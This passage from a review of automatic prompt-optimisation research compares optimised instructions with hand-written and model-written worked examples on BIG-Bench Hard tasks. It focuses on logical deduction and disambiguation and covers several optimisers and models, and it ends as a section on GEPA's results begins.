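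The starting prompt can matter a great deal on other tasks. On tracking shuffled objects, the PaLM 2-L search that started from the empty prompt ended with an instruction that begins "Claire has the blue ball, Gertrude has the black ball", a made-up statement about one puzzle. This instruction scored 16.5 per cent on the test questions, against 61.5 per cent for "Let's think step by step." That prompt also scored higher on the training questions, 58 per cent to 32, so the search would have kept it if it had tried it. A search that started from "Let's solve the problem." reached 63.5 per cent. On logical deduction and disambiguation, starting from that sentence gave slightly lower results than starting from the empty prompt.

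### Floor effects with a weaker model

Comparing instructions can only reveal differences in reasoning if the model can solve some of the questions. In *Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models as Prompt Optimizers*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested six optimisers on Llama-2-7b-chat, a small, 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model from Meta. GPT-3.5-turbo generated the instructions, and every search started from "Let's think step by step.", placed after the question. The team used a fifth of each task's questions for the search, a fifth for validation and the remaining three fifths for testing.

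One of the six is the team's own optimiser, GPO. Like OPRO, it shows the proposing model earlier instructions with their scores, but it differs in two ways:

- It selects the seven earlier instructions closest in meaning to the current one, instead of those with the highest scores.
- It limits how many words the proposing model may change, and it tightens the limit as the search goes on, so that large changes come early and small ones late.

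The other five are APE, ProTeGi, OPRO, PE2 (which combines past prompts with criticism of errors), and an adaptation of a standard technique for training neural networks. The table shows the results, in per cent, on the four relevant sets of questions.

| Task | Guessing | Empty prompt | "Let's think step by step." | OPRO | GPO | Range of all six optimisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction, three objects | 33.3 | 45.1 | 36.1 | 36.8 | 41.7 | 34.7–42.4 |
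| Logical deduction, five objects | 20.0 | 20.8 | 22.9 | 23.9 | 23.6 | 22.9–25.7 |
| Logical deduction, seven objects | 14.3 | 19.4 | 17.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 12.5–18.8 |
| Disambiguation | 33.3 | 53.5 | 37.5 | 29.2 | 47.9 | 29.2–47.9 |

On disambiguation and on the three-object and seven-object puzzles, the empty prompt beat every optimised instruction. The accuracies correspond to about 144 test questions per task. With that many questions, guessing would usually score between 9 and 20 per cent on the seven-object puzzles and between about 13 and 27 per cent on the five-object puzzles. All eight prompts fall within these ranges. Llama-2-7b-chat solved almost none of these puzzles except by chance, so the order of the prompts on them is mostly noise.

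The three-object puzzles and disambiguation are more informative, because the model scored clearly above guessing on both with the empty prompt. Allowing for lucky guesses, it solved about 18 per cent of the puzzles and 30 per cent of the disambiguation questions. Every instruction in the comparison lowered those shares.

On disambiguation, GPO beat "Let's think step by step." by 10 points but lost to the empty prompt by almost 6, so whether it improved on the baseline depends on which baseline is used. Its search started from "Let's think step by step.", which scored 16 points below the empty prompt, and recovered only part of that loss. OPRO ended 8 points below the same starting sentence. Tang and colleagues allowed it at most three passes through the training questions, a much shorter search than the 200 steps Yang and colleagues ran in the original OPRO experiments.

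The optimisers did help Llama-2-7b-chat on other tasks. GPO raised accuracy from 6.9 to 28.5 per cent on identifying geometric shapes and from 27.1 to 50.7 on recommending films. It averaged 35.4 per cent over all 27 sets, against 30.5 for the empty prompt and 29.9 for "Let's think step by step." The failure on disambiguation therefore can't come from a general inability of this model to use instructions.

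The abstract reports an additional improvement of "up to 56.8%" on BBH over earlier optimisers. That figure matches the relative difference in gains over "Let's think step by step.", where GPO gained 5.52 points and the next best optimiser gained 3.52. The two optimisers differ by 2 points in accuracy.

The per-task accuracies may each come from a single search run. Tang and colleagues describe their results as averages over three runs, but 31 of the 32 accuracies for these four sets correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 144, which an average of three different runs would seldom do. The accuracies also have no margins of error.

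### Seven optimisers on a recent small model

Language models of similar size have since become much better at both tasks. In *GFLOWPO*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared seven optimisers on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Each optimiser searched with 50 labelled questions, and the team tested the result on 100 others. For logical deduction, they used the five-object puzzles.

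Their own optimiser, GFlowPO, trains a small language model to write better instructions, whereas OPRO leaves the proposing model unchanged. It rewards each instruction *z* by

*R*(*z*) = *A*(*z*) × *p*(*z*)

Here *A*(*z*) is the number of training questions that the scorer model answers correctly with the instruction, plus a small constant. *p*(*z*) is the probability that an untrained copy of the writing model would produce the instruction, which favours natural wording. The writing model is trained to produce each instruction with a probability proportional to its reward, so it continues to produce a variety of good instructions. The program also stores instructions it has already scored and trains on them again, which reduces calls to the scorer model. Each request to the writing model includes two past instructions chosen at random and one from the five best.

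Among the six competing methods, GEPA revises prompts in response to errors, and EvoPrompt uses evolutionary search. PromptWizard and GRACE also use a model's feedback on earlier prompts, while StablePrompt and PRL use reinforcement learning to train a model that writes prompts. The table gives the average test accuracy over three runs, in per cent, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Optimiser | Logical deduction, five objects | Disambiguation |
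|---|---|---|
| EvoPrompt | 72.3 ± 0.6 | 67.7 ± 3.1 |
| PromptWizard | 69.3 ± 3.5 | 69.7 ± 5.5 |
| GRACE | 70.3 ± 3.8 | 64.3 ± 9.6 |
| PRL | 67.7 ± 1.5 | 74.0 ± 3.6 |
| GEPA | 65.3 ± 0.6 | 69.3 ± 2.9 |
| StablePrompt | 70.7 ± 0.6 | 66.0 ± 7.6 |
| GFlowPO | 76.7 ± 2.1 | 72.7 ± 0.6 |

These scores are three times those of Llama-2-7b-chat on the five-object puzzles, so floor effects are no longer a problem. But the comparison includes no empty prompt or hand-written instruction, so it can rank the optimisers against one another but can't show whether any of them improved on the bare question.

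The optimisers also rank differently on the two tasks, with PRL first on disambiguation and second to last on deduction. For six of the seven optimisers, repeated runs varied more on disambiguation than on deduction. GRACE's standard deviation of 9.6 means its best and worst runs were at least 16 points apart. Such variation would be expected if a search only sometimes happens to find a wording that fits the answer key, although the small test sets also add noise.

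### Hand-written instructions as the rival

Cho and colleagues did include a hand-written instruction in two other experiments on disambiguation. The first used the original BIG-Bench version of the task and Gemma-7B, an instruction-tuned model from Google, with 30 questions for the search and 228 for the test. The program took the option label to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer. The model therefore wrote no reasoning, and a badly formatted answer couldn't lower the score.

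The hand-written instruction scored 52.2 per cent. GFlowPO averaged 64.8 and GEPA 66.2, while PromptWizard and GRACE scored about the same as the hand-written instruction, at 52.9 and 51.3. The better optimisers' gains can't come from tidier answers, so they are good evidence that a prompt's content can affect disambiguation even in an instruction-tuned model. It is less clear that the instruction itself caused the gains. Many of the prompts GFlowPO generated for other tasks copy solved questions into the instruction, and a prompt made of worked examples scored 64.3 per cent here.

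The second experiment used GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model, on six BBH tasks. The hand-written instruction for disambiguation told the model to weigh each possible antecedent and to say so if the reference was truly ambiguous. The model scored 64 per cent with this instruction and 67 with GFlowPO's, a difference of three questions if the test had 100 questions as before. On geometric shapes, GFlowPO's instruction raised the score by 23 points. The optimised instruction for that task includes a list matching numbers of corners to answer letters, a kind of fact that a search can easily extract from labelled questions.

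GFlowPO's instruction for disambiguation also includes a rule: "The pronoun refers to the subject of the sentence unless context clearly indicates otherwise." The rule gives the right answer for "The chief told the counselor that they took the day off", where the chief is the subject. It fails on "Bailey will plan to meet the director at his office". Nothing in that sentence rules out Bailey, so the rule gives Bailey, but the answer key has "ambiguous". The instruction also says to choose "ambiguous" if the antecedent is unclear, but the model must still judge when that is the case, as it would without the rule.

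### Which task responds, and in which models

Instructions improve disambiguation in more models than they improve logical deduction. Optimised instructions beat the empty prompt on disambiguation with both Google models in the OPRO experiments, and some beat a hand-written instruction with Gemma-7B. The gain is largest for PaLM 2-L, which had no instruction tuning, and small for text-bison and GPT-4.1. The exception is Llama-2-7b-chat, which did worse with every instruction.

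On logical deduction, only PaLM 2-L shows a clear gain over the empty prompt. The puzzles include all their rules, so an instruction adds little once a model understands that it should solve them. A weak model such as Llama-2-7b-chat fails on the longer puzzles however the prompt is worded. Strong models may already do too well to improve much. When Cho and colleagues chose six tasks for GPT-4.1, they excluded those on which it was nearly perfect without optimisation, and logical deduction was not among the six.

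## Direct trials against hand-written worked examples

The searches described so far compared optimised instructions with an empty prompt, a hand-written instruction or another optimiser's output. Hand-written worked examples with reasoning are a stronger baseline, and they beat "Let's think step by step" in Kojima and colleagues' experiments. A trial against them isolates the effect of the prompt only if both prompts are tested with the same scorer model, questions and answer-length limit. The first comparisons, on maths problems, do not meet all these conditions.

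### Maths problems

Yang and colleagues claim only that OPRO's best instructions match few-shot chain-of-thought prompting with PaLM 2-L. The best one, the "deep breath" sentence, scored 80.2 per cent on GSM8K. However, their GSM8K results list only zero-shot baselines, and don't show what the worked examples scored or under what conditions. For each pair of models, they also list the instruction with the highest test accuracy, which slightly favours the optimised instructions.

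Fernando and colleagues report a much larger advantage, with Promptbreeder's zero-shot prompt beating hand-written worked examples by 25 points on GSM8K, but the two prompts ran on different models. Promptbreeder used PaLM 2-L, while the scores for the hand-written examples come from an earlier paper that used text-davinci-003. The table, in per cent, also includes Plan-and-Solve, a hand-written zero-shot instruction to make a plan first. Its scores on both models show how much the change of model matters by itself.

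| Dataset | Promptbreeder, zero-shot (PaLM 2-L) | Promptbreeder, few-shot (PaLM 2-L) | Hand-written examples (text-davinci-003) | Plan-and-Solve (text-davinci-003) | Plan-and-Solve (PaLM 2-L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 99.7 | 100.0 | 93.6 | 91.8 | 92.5 |
| SingleEq | 96.4 | 98.9 | 93.5 | 94.7 | 94.7 |
| AddSub | 87.8 | 87.1 | 91.6 | 92.2 | 74.4 |
| SVAMP | 90.2 | 93.7 | 80.3 | 75.7 | 86.3 |
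| StrategyQA | 71.8 | 80.2 | 71.2 | 65.4 | 50.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 85.4 | 85.9 | 78.3 | 71.9 | 73.3 |
| AQuA-RAT | 62.2 | 64.6 | 48.4 | 46.0 | 39.4 |
| GSM8K | 83.9 | 83.5 | 58.4 | 59.3 | 60.5 |

With the same Plan-and-Solve instruction, PaLM 2-L scored 18 points lower than text-davinci-003 on AddSub and 11 points higher on SVAMP. On GSM8K the two models scored almost the same with that instruction, but "Let's think step by step" scored 56.4 per cent with text-davinci-003 and 71.8 per cent with PaLM 2-L in the OPRO experiments. If Yang and colleagues are right that worked examples score about 80 per cent with PaLM 2-L, Promptbreeder's lead on GSM8K shrinks from 25 points to about 4. The test questions probably differ too, because Fernando and colleagues searched for prompts on half of each of the first four datasets and tested on the other half.

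The two Promptbreeder columns do use the same model. The few-shot version adds worked examples that Promptbreeder collected from PaLM 2-L's own correct solutions during the search. It beat the zero-shot version on six of the eight datasets, by 8 points on StrategyQA and by less on the other five. On GSM8K it scored 0.4 points lower.

*Reprompting* (Xu, Banburski-Fahey and Jojic, 2023) tested hand-written and model-written examples on one model, gpt-3.5-turbo. The program has the model solve 20 training questions without examples. It then repeatedly picks five of those solutions and uses them as worked examples for another training question. It stores the new solution if the answer is right and usually discards it if the answer is wrong. After up to 20,000 rounds, the five best solutions become the few-shot prompt. A search cost about 80 dollars.

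On GSM8K the model-written examples scored 79.5 per cent and the hand-written ones 75.6. On the seven subjects of MATH, a set of competition problems, the model-written examples ranged from 6 points better in counting to 10 points worse in prealgebra. With the scorer model held fixed, they led by only 0.1 points on average across GSM8K and the seven subjects.

### Instructions without examples on BIG-Bench Hard

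Wang and colleagues ran the PromptAgent experiments on six tasks that they describe as part of BBH. GPT-3.5 answered the same test questions with every prompt. The main description of the experiments does not state a limit on answer length. The table shows the accuracy of four prompts in per cent. The worked examples are the standard hand-written ones with reasoning, and the last two columns show results for optimised instructions without examples.

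| Task | Test questions | "Let's think step by step" | Hand-written examples | APE | PromptAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penguins in a table | 79 | 74.7 | 74.7 | 79.7 | 87.3 |
| Geometric shapes | 200 | 32.0 | 54.0 | 49.0 | 67.0 |
| Epistemic reasoning | 500 | 53.2 | 72.0 | 70.8 | 80.6 |
| Object counting | 500 | 54.2 | 96.0 | 71.6 | 86.0 |
| Temporal sequences | 500 | 73.4 | 62.6 | 85.6 | 93.4 |
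| Causal judgement | 100 | 61.0 | 65.0 | 57.0 | 67.0 |
| Average | | 58.1 | 70.7 | 69.0 | 80.2 |

PromptAgent's instructions beat the hand-written examples on five tasks and by 9.5 points on average. This is the best evidence in these trials that an instruction alone can beat worked examples, because both were tested with the same model and questions. But the average lead falls to 5.2 points without temporal sequences, a task where the hand-written examples did worse than "Let's think step by step". The lead is two questions out of 100 on causal judgement and ten out of 79 on the penguins task. PromptAgent scored 79.7 per cent on the penguins task in a later comparison, for which Wang and colleagues slightly changed some prompts. That score would cut the lead to four questions.

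The hand-written examples had some disadvantages. PromptAgent could draw on 70 to 500 training questions per task, and Wang and colleagues chose the best of three search settings for each task by its score on training questions. The examples weren't tuned in this way. Epistemic reasoning also isn't among the 23 BBH tasks, so the standard BBH examples don't cover it.

APE's instructions, which came from a simpler search, scored lower than the hand-written examples on four of the six tasks. They scored higher than "Let's think step by step" on five tasks, and averaged 11 points higher across all six.

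An instruction did far worse in the trial by Xu and colleagues, which included logical deduction. They compared their method with ProTeGi, the error-driven optimiser, again using gpt-3.5-turbo. They tested every prompt on the same questions and limited each answer to 500 tokens (words or parts of words). The logical deduction percentages correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 750, so the test must have pooled the puzzles with three, five and seven objects. Guessing would score about 22.5 per cent.

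| Prompt | Logical deduction (%) |
|---|---|
| General instruction to reason step by step, no examples | 35.1 |
| 20 examples with bare answers | 46.4 |
| Hand-written examples with reasoning | 63.1 |
| ProTeGi's optimised instruction | 28.0 |
| Auto-CoT: examples the model solved without guidance | 53.2 |
| Reprompting: examples from the repeated search | 66.3 |

ProTeGi's instruction scored 35 points below the hand-written examples and 7 below the general instruction. Xu and colleagues attribute the 7-point gap to the puzzles, which require a model to try many strategies before it finds one that works. An instruction that names no strategy leaves the model to find its own, while the worked examples demonstrate one, the row with gaps.

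Part of the 35-point difference may come from the measurement. For the hand-written examples, the program extracted answers by the original BBH rule. For all other prompts, it looked for an answer between two tags, which the model had to write correctly. The 500-token limit on all prompts' outputs may also have contributed, since a model that copies the compact style of the worked examples is less likely to reach it than one that tries out possible orderings in prose.

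ProTeGi also scored 6 to 22 points below the hand-written examples on the other four tasks in this trial (penguins, geometric shapes, object counting and temporal sequences). The PromptAgent trial included the same four tasks. On these, the hand-written examples averaged 71.8 per cent in Wang and colleagues' trial and 71.9 in Xu and colleagues', which suggests that the two set-ups were similar. The optimised instructions averaged 55.6 for ProTeGi, 71.5 for APE and 83.4 for PromptAgent. Whether an instruction outperforms the examples therefore depends a great deal on the optimiser, and perhaps on how well the researchers who tested it had adapted it to the tasks.

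### Worked examples that a model wrote

On the same four tasks, the examples from Reprompting averaged 87.2 per cent, 15 points more than the hand-written ones. On logical deduction the gain was only 3.2 points, or 24 questions out of 750, which could easily be due to chance. When Xu and colleagues removed parts of their search program one at a time, the resulting examples scored between 54.7 and 61.9 per cent on logical deduction, below the hand-written ones.

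The small margin makes sense because the hand-written examples already contained most of the useful method. Xu and colleagues note that the model's solutions to the ordering puzzles resemble the hand-written ones. In one series of solutions, the model learned to rearrange the clues first, taking those that fix a position ("the red book is second from the left") before those that only compare two objects. The model's examples also worked with another model, text-davinci-003, scoring 65.9 per cent, whereas a search that relied on text-davinci-003 alone reached 53.7 per cent.

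Across the 12 BBH tasks in their experiments, the model-written examples beat the hand-written ones on ten and led by an average of 15.5 points. Some of that lead comes from poor results with the hand-written examples, which scored at least 10 points lower than a zero-shot prompt on three tasks. On one of them, film recommendation, they scored 25.6 per cent, about what guessing among four options would give, while the zero-shot prompt scored 59.2. Either the examples misled the model or the extraction rule missed many of its answers. Without those three tasks, the average lead is 9.4 points. The model-written prompts also had five examples each, compared with three in the standard hand-written prompts.

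In *Automatic Engineering of Long Prompts*, Hsieh, Si and colleagues (2023) kept the hand-written examples and changed only their wording. Their program splits the prompt into sentences, picks one, has a model paraphrase it, and tests the new prompt on training questions. It keeps the four best versions and uses earlier successes and failures to choose which sentence to change next. It could change 25 sentences in the logical deduction prompt and 37 in the disambiguation prompt. Each search could test up to 50 prompts, with text-bison as the scorer model. The team used half of each task's 250 questions for the search and the other half for testing, and repeated each search three times.

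| Prompt | Disambiguation (%) | Logical deduction, five objects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original hand-written examples | 58.0 | 38.8 |
| Only the "Let's think step by step" sentences reworded | 61.8 | 50.3 |
| Any sentence reworded, keeping one best version | 63.4 | 51.3 |
| Any sentence reworded, full method | 68.0 | 54.7 |

The full method gained 10 points on disambiguation and 16 on logical deduction. The scores for the reworded prompts come from the test half, while the score for the original prompt appears to come from all 250 questions. Chance alone typically moves a score on 125 questions by about 4 points, so the gain on logical deduction is fairly secure and the one on disambiguation less so. The reworded prompts scored higher on the training half than on the test half, by 5 points for logical deduction and 2 for disambiguation, which is the usual generalisation gap.

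The changes look trivial and add no new method for solving the puzzles. In the logical deduction prompt from one search, "Eli finished last" became "Eli came in last place", and "Let's think step by step" became "Let's think things through one step at a time". Rewording only the "Let's think step by step" sentences, with OPRO's search method, produced 11.5 of the 16 points gained on logical deduction but less than 4 of the 10 gained on disambiguation. Hsieh and colleagues think that rewriting this one sentence is unlikely to help much with long prompts. The average gain over eight tasks was 3.4 points, compared with 8.2 for the full method, which supports their view, but logical deduction is an exception.

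Paraphrasing can also damage an example. In a prompt for judging whether arguments are valid, the rewriting model turned "if not A, then B" into "if B, then not A", changing its meaning. This raised training accuracy but lowered test accuracy. The program relied on a score from 125 questions and missed the error, which a person checking the prompt would probably have caught.

### Examples made without hand-written reasoning

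Two other studies of BBH tasks use examples but leave out the standard hand-written reasoning, so they provide less evidence on the main question. In *Self-ICL*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) had the model invent three new questions similar to each test question, answer them, and use the results as examples, which requires no labelled data. They compared this method with a prompt containing three real questions and their answers, without reasoning. They tested all the prompts on text-davinci-003 with the same 250 questions per set and the same 1,024-token limit. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

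| Questions | Task description only | "Let's think step by step" | Three real examples, answers only | Invented examples, answers only | Invented examples, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disambiguation | 64.0 | 64.8 | 68.8 | 68.0 | 67.6 |
| Logical deduction, three objects | 56.0 | 58.8 | 64.4 | 65.6 | 64.8 |
| Logical deduction, five objects | 41.2 | 37.6 | 45.6 | 40.4 | 40.8 |
| Logical deduction, seven objects | 43.6 | 39.6 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 36.0 |

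On disambiguation, every kind of example beat both zero-shot prompts, but only by 3 to 5 points. The invented examples scored within three questions of the real ones, although the model had to guess their answers. This is a little surprising if examples help mainly by showing which pronouns the answer key counts as ambiguous, since a model can't learn that from its own guesses. The examples may instead have shown the answer format or the range of options.

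On the ordering puzzles, examples raised scores by about 6 to 10 points with three objects but did not consistently help with five or seven. Across all three sizes, the model scored 50.0 per cent with the real examples. Xu and colleagues got 65.9 per cent from the same model with examples that spelled out the reasoning. Questions with bare answers are therefore a poor substitute for full worked examples on this task, although the two experiments differ in other ways.

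Wang, An and colleagues (2024), in *One Prompt is not Enough*, combined instructions found by search with real solved questions. Their method, Mixture-of-Prompts, groups the training questions by meaning, finds an instruction for each group, and sends each test question to the prompt of the nearest group. On disambiguation it averaged 64 per cent over three runs, compared with 48 for instructions that OPRO found with GPT-3.5-Turbo. OPRO's result had a standard deviation of 7 points.

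The 16-point gap may overstate the benefit of adding examples, because the bare instruction may have been unusually poor. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the model that Mixture-of-Prompts mainly used, scored 60 per cent on disambiguation with only a task description. Compared with that score, the examples and instructions together gained 4 points. The disambiguation comparison doesn't include the hand-written BBH examples.

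### Two ways for hand-written examples to lose

Instructions without examples can beat hand-written examples, but there is more evidence that examples written or reworded by a model can. In the two BBH trials, instructions from PromptAgent, APE and ProTeGi beat hand-written examples in 7 of 17 comparisons, and five of those wins were PromptAgent's. Examples that a model wrote or reworded won 20 of 25. Reprompting won 10 of 12, the rewording method won 8 of 8, and Auto-CoT, which doesn't improve its examples after writing them, won 2 of 5.

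These counts favour whichever method the researchers designed themselves. PromptAgent won in its designers' own trial, where APE lost. ProTeGi and Auto-CoT lost in a trial by the designers of Reprompting. The researchers may have set up their own methods more carefully, even without meaning to. Neither team had a stake in the hand-written examples. Suzgun and colleagues tested those examples on Codex, text-davinci-002 and PaLM, and later teams used them unchanged on other models, but the searches tuned each new prompt to the model that would answer. Hsieh and colleagues' results suggest how much tuning can help, since 50 rounds of paraphrasing raised the same examples' scores by 8.2 points on average.

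The case for instructions is weaker still on logical deduction and disambiguation. ProTeGi lost by 35 points in the only direct trial on logical deduction. None of these studies compared an optimised instruction with the standard worked examples on disambiguation.

Disambiguation scores for text-bison allow an indirect comparison. OPRO's instructions scored between 71.5 and 75.5 per cent, and the empty prompt scored 68.5. Hsieh and colleagues' original examples scored 58.0 and their reworded ones 68.0. On these figures, the hand-written examples lowered accuracy, and rewording them only brought it back to about the level of the empty prompt. But Chen and colleagues measured 33.3 per cent for text-bison with a task description and no examples, which is no better than guessing. Without examples or optimised instructions, text-bison's scores on the same task therefore differ by 35 points between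 papers, far more than the gaps between the prompts above.

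## Matched-budget experiments on instructions and examples

Scores differ so much between papers that a fair test of instructions against examples needs one team to measure both under the same conditions. Wan and colleagues ran such a test in 2024, giving each search the same number of trials. They also tried prompts that combine an optimised instruction with optimised examples.

### Thirty combinations

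Their main experiment used text-bison, the instruction-tuned version of Google's PaLM 2, on 26 sets of BBH questions, including disambiguation and all three sizes of logical deduction. As in the OPRO experiments, the searches could use 20 per cent of each set, usually 50 questions, and the other 80 per cent was used for testing.

The instruction was either "Let's think step by step." or the result of a search by APE, ProTeGi, PromptAgent or OPRO. All four searches started from that sentence and used text-unicorn, a larger Google model, to write candidate instructions. Each search could try 32 instructions on the 50 questions, which takes 1,600 answers from the scorer model.

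No person wrote the examples. The program ran the scorer model on the 50 questions with the chosen instruction and kept the correct answers, including their reasoning. It then completed the prompt in one of six ways:

- **None:** the prompt contains only the instruction.
- **Random:** it adds three of the correct answers, picked at random.
- **Nearest:** for each test question, it adds the three whose questions are closest in meaning.
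- **Diverse:** it groups the questions by meaning and adds one from the centre of each of three groups.
- **Random search:** it draws 32 random sets of three, tests each on the 50 questions and keeps the best set.
- **Mutation:** it starts with eight random sets, then repeatedly copies the best one with a single example swapped, until it has tested 32 sets.

The table gives the average test accuracy of all thirty combinations, in per cent.

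| Instruction | None | Random | Nearest | Diverse | Random search | Mutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step." | 60.3 | 66.9 | 66.1 | 66.7 | 71.2 | 72.9 |
| APE | 65.0 | 69.1 | 69.0 | 70.8 | 75.9 | 76.3 |
| ProTeGi | 68.1 | 70.8 | 70.0 | 69.3 | 75.9 | 77.3 |
| PromptAgent | 65.7 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 67.4 | 72.5 | 72.8 |
| OPRO | 63.0 | 68.5 | 68.3 | 67.6 | 73.0 | 73.1 |

The best instruction search raised the average from 60.3 to 68.1 per cent. The best example search raised it to 72.9 without changing the instruction, and the two together reached 77.3. Three random examples scored 66.9, higher than the scores of three of the four instruction searches without examples. With the unchanged instruction, nearest and diverse examples did no better than random ones. The larger gains came from testing whole sets of examples on labelled questions.

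The 77.3 per cent prompt took 64 trials, 32 for the instruction and 32 for the examples. Wan and colleagues therefore tested a total of 32 trials divided between the two. With 8 trials for ProTeGi's instruction and 24 for the examples, the average was 76.4 per cent, still 3.5 points above examples alone. When they cut the example search to 16 trials, it averaged 71.5 per cent, about the same as ProTeGi's 32-trial instruction with random examples.

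The instruction searches used more computation than the example searches for the same number of trials, because they also called the larger model that writes candidates. But 32 trials may be too few for some instruction searches, since a full OPRO run tries up to 1,600 instructions. Wan and colleagues partly checked this by giving Promptbreeder 240 trials on four tasks. Their own combined search, with 100 trials, scored 0.5 to 4.5 points higher than Promptbreeder on three tasks and 5 points lower on the fourth. Promptbreeder can also evolve examples, so this comparison doesn't show how well a long search for instructions alone would do.

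Example search also beat instruction search with three other models. The table gives the highest average in each category, in per cent. The GPT-3.5 figures cover 11 sets of questions, and the other figures cover 26.

| Scorer model | Neither | Instruction search alone | Example search alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 (text-bison) | 60.3 | 68.1 | 72.9 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 63.1 | 65.9 | 75.8 | 79.0 |
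| GPT-3.5 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 76.8 | 80.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 75.1 | 80.4 | 83.3 | 85.0 |

Gemini 1.5 Flash accepts very long prompts, so Wan and colleagues also tested it with every correct answer from the search questions in the prompt. It averaged 80.4 per cent with all of them and 83.3 per cent with three well-chosen ones.

### Logical deduction and disambiguation

The advantage of combining the two searches disappears on the logical deduction puzzles. The next table compares ProTeGi's instruction with examples found by mutation. The logical deduction figures are averages over the three-, five- and seven-object versions.

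| Scorer model | Task | Neither | ProTeGi's instruction | Optimised examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | Logical deduction | 56.0 | 62.0 | 61.5 | 61.5 |
| PaLM 2 | Disambiguation | 66.5 | 64.5 | 70.5 | 67.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Logical deduction | 57.2 | 59.0 | 67.3 | 67.0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Disambiguation | 53.5 | 66.5 | 67.0 | 73.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Logical deduction | 69.3 | 77.3 | 79.3 | 78.2 |
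| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Disambiguation | 33.5 | 58.5 | 68.5 | 66.5 |

Optimised examples beat the optimised instruction in five of the six rows, but two of those leads are 2 points or less. Chance typically moves a score on the 200 disambiguation questions by about 3 points. Once the prompt had good examples, adding ProTeGi's instruction did not help on logical deduction, and on disambiguation it helped only Gemini 1.0 Pro.

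The starting instruction, "Let's think step by step.", scored 33.5 per cent with Gemini 1.5 Flash on disambiguation, which is no better than guessing. With text-bison it scored 66.5 per cent, compared with 6.0 per cent in the OPRO experiments. Wan and colleagues' template asks the model to put its final choice between answer tags, which supports the suspicion that the OPRO score reflected unreadable answers.

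Wan and colleagues print the best examples they found for disambiguation with PaLM 2. Two have clear pronouns and one is ambiguous, the same mix as in the hand-written prompt, but the reasoning is much shorter. For "The chief encouraged the writer because she wrote a good book", the model's reasoning is only that "she" refers to the writer. It doesn't try each person in the pronoun's place. PaLM 2 scored 71.5 per cent with this prompt, so examples can work on this task without demonstrating a method.

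On other tasks, the method shown in the examples clearly mattered. One BBH task describes seven people who repeatedly swap objects or partners. PaLM 2 scored 38 per cent with a general step-by-step instruction and 52 per cent with the best optimised instruction, which told it to track several pieces of information and pay attention to each swap. It scored 85 per cent with optimised examples. These examples list what both people had before and after each swap, and the model copied this pattern.

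Examples can also lead a model to skip reasoning. On a sarcasm-detection task, the best examples gave answers without reasoning steps. The model did the same, despite the instruction to "move forward in stages", and its score rose from 73 to 87 per cent.

### Examples inside optimised instructions

An instruction search can accidentally add examples to a prompt. When ProTeGi revises a prompt after mistakes, the model writing the new version sometimes copies the missed questions into it instead of writing a general instruction based on them.

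Wan and colleagues examined this on hyperbaton, a BBH task about the order of adjectives. ProTeGi's best prompt had a list of rules, a mnemonic and four worked questions. The rules put opinion before size, while the mnemonic puts size before opinion. The questions still carried labels such as "Label: a Prediction: b", left over from the report of the scorer model's mistakes. Wan and colleagues then tested the parts of the prompt separately:

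| Prompt | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step." | 55.5 |
| ProTeGi's full prompt | 84.5 |
| Only its embedded examples | 80.5 |
| The prompt without its embedded examples | 71.0 |

Most of the gain remained without the rules. The rules alone scored 15.5 points higher than the starting sentence, but adding them to the examples gained only 4 points. In other cases the whole instruction was an example. The best instruction for multi-step arithmetic was a solved equation with a hint, which scored 74.5 per cent.

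This makes a high zero-shot score weaker evidence that good instructions are powerful. It also means the instruction-only column in the large table includes some benefit from examples. However, the hyperbaton experiment covers one prompt for one task, and Wan and colleagues don't report how often optimised instructions contain examples.

### Which gains carried over to new questions

Wan and colleagues found a smaller generalisation gap (the drop in accuracy from search questions to test questions) for optimised examples than for optimised instructions in every combination of model and benchmark they compared. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, instruction search raised accuracy on the search questions at least as much as example search did, but the gain didn't carry over to the test. With PaLM 2, optimised examples scored 72.8 per cent on the MMLU test when combined with "Let's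 think step by step." and 72.3 per cent when combined with ProTeGi's instruction.

Small search sets hurt instruction search more than example search. With only 5 or 10 labelled questions, ProTeGi's instructions did no better than the starting sentence, while example search lost little. This may be because example search can only choose among answers the model already got right, while instruction search can write anything, including rules that happen to fit a few questions.

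### MIPROv2 and GEPA

A year later, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, reached the opposite conclusion. They reported that their optimiser, which rewrites only instructions, beat MIPROv2, which tunes instructions and examples together.

MIPROv2 searches jointly over instructions and examples, much like the method that performed best in Wan and colleagues' experiment. According to *PrefPO* (2026), a language model proposes instructions, and the program collects examples by checking the scorer model's outputs against the correct answers. It then looks for the best combination using Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores of the combinations tried so far and uses it to decide which to try next.

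GEPA works as follows:

1. It divides the labelled questions into a feedback set and a selection set, and scores the starting prompt on the selection set.
2. It picks a prompt to revise. For each selection question, it notes which prompts scored highest. It drops any prompt that another one dominates, then draws from the rest, favouring those that lead on more questions.
3. It runs the chosen prompt on a few feedback questions and records the model's reasoning, its scores and any written comments from the scoring program.
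4. It shows this record to a language model, which works out what went wrong and writes a new prompt.
5. It tests the new prompt on the same few questions. If the score improves, it scores the prompt on the whole selection set and adds it to the pool.
6. When the budget runs out, it returns the prompt with the highest average on the selection set.

Step 2 keeps prompts that are good at unusual questions, even if their average score is mediocre. Agrawal and colleagues tested this step on four tasks with Qwen3 8B. The starting prompts averaged 48.8 per cent. GEPA reached 61.3 per cent with this step, compared with 54.9 when it always revised the best prompt and 54.0 when it revised the best four.

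Step 3 can give the reflecting model more information than ProTeGi's record of right and wrong answers. For example, a program that scores code can return compiler errors, and one that scores instruction following can list the requirements an answer missed.

### GEPA's results on six tasks

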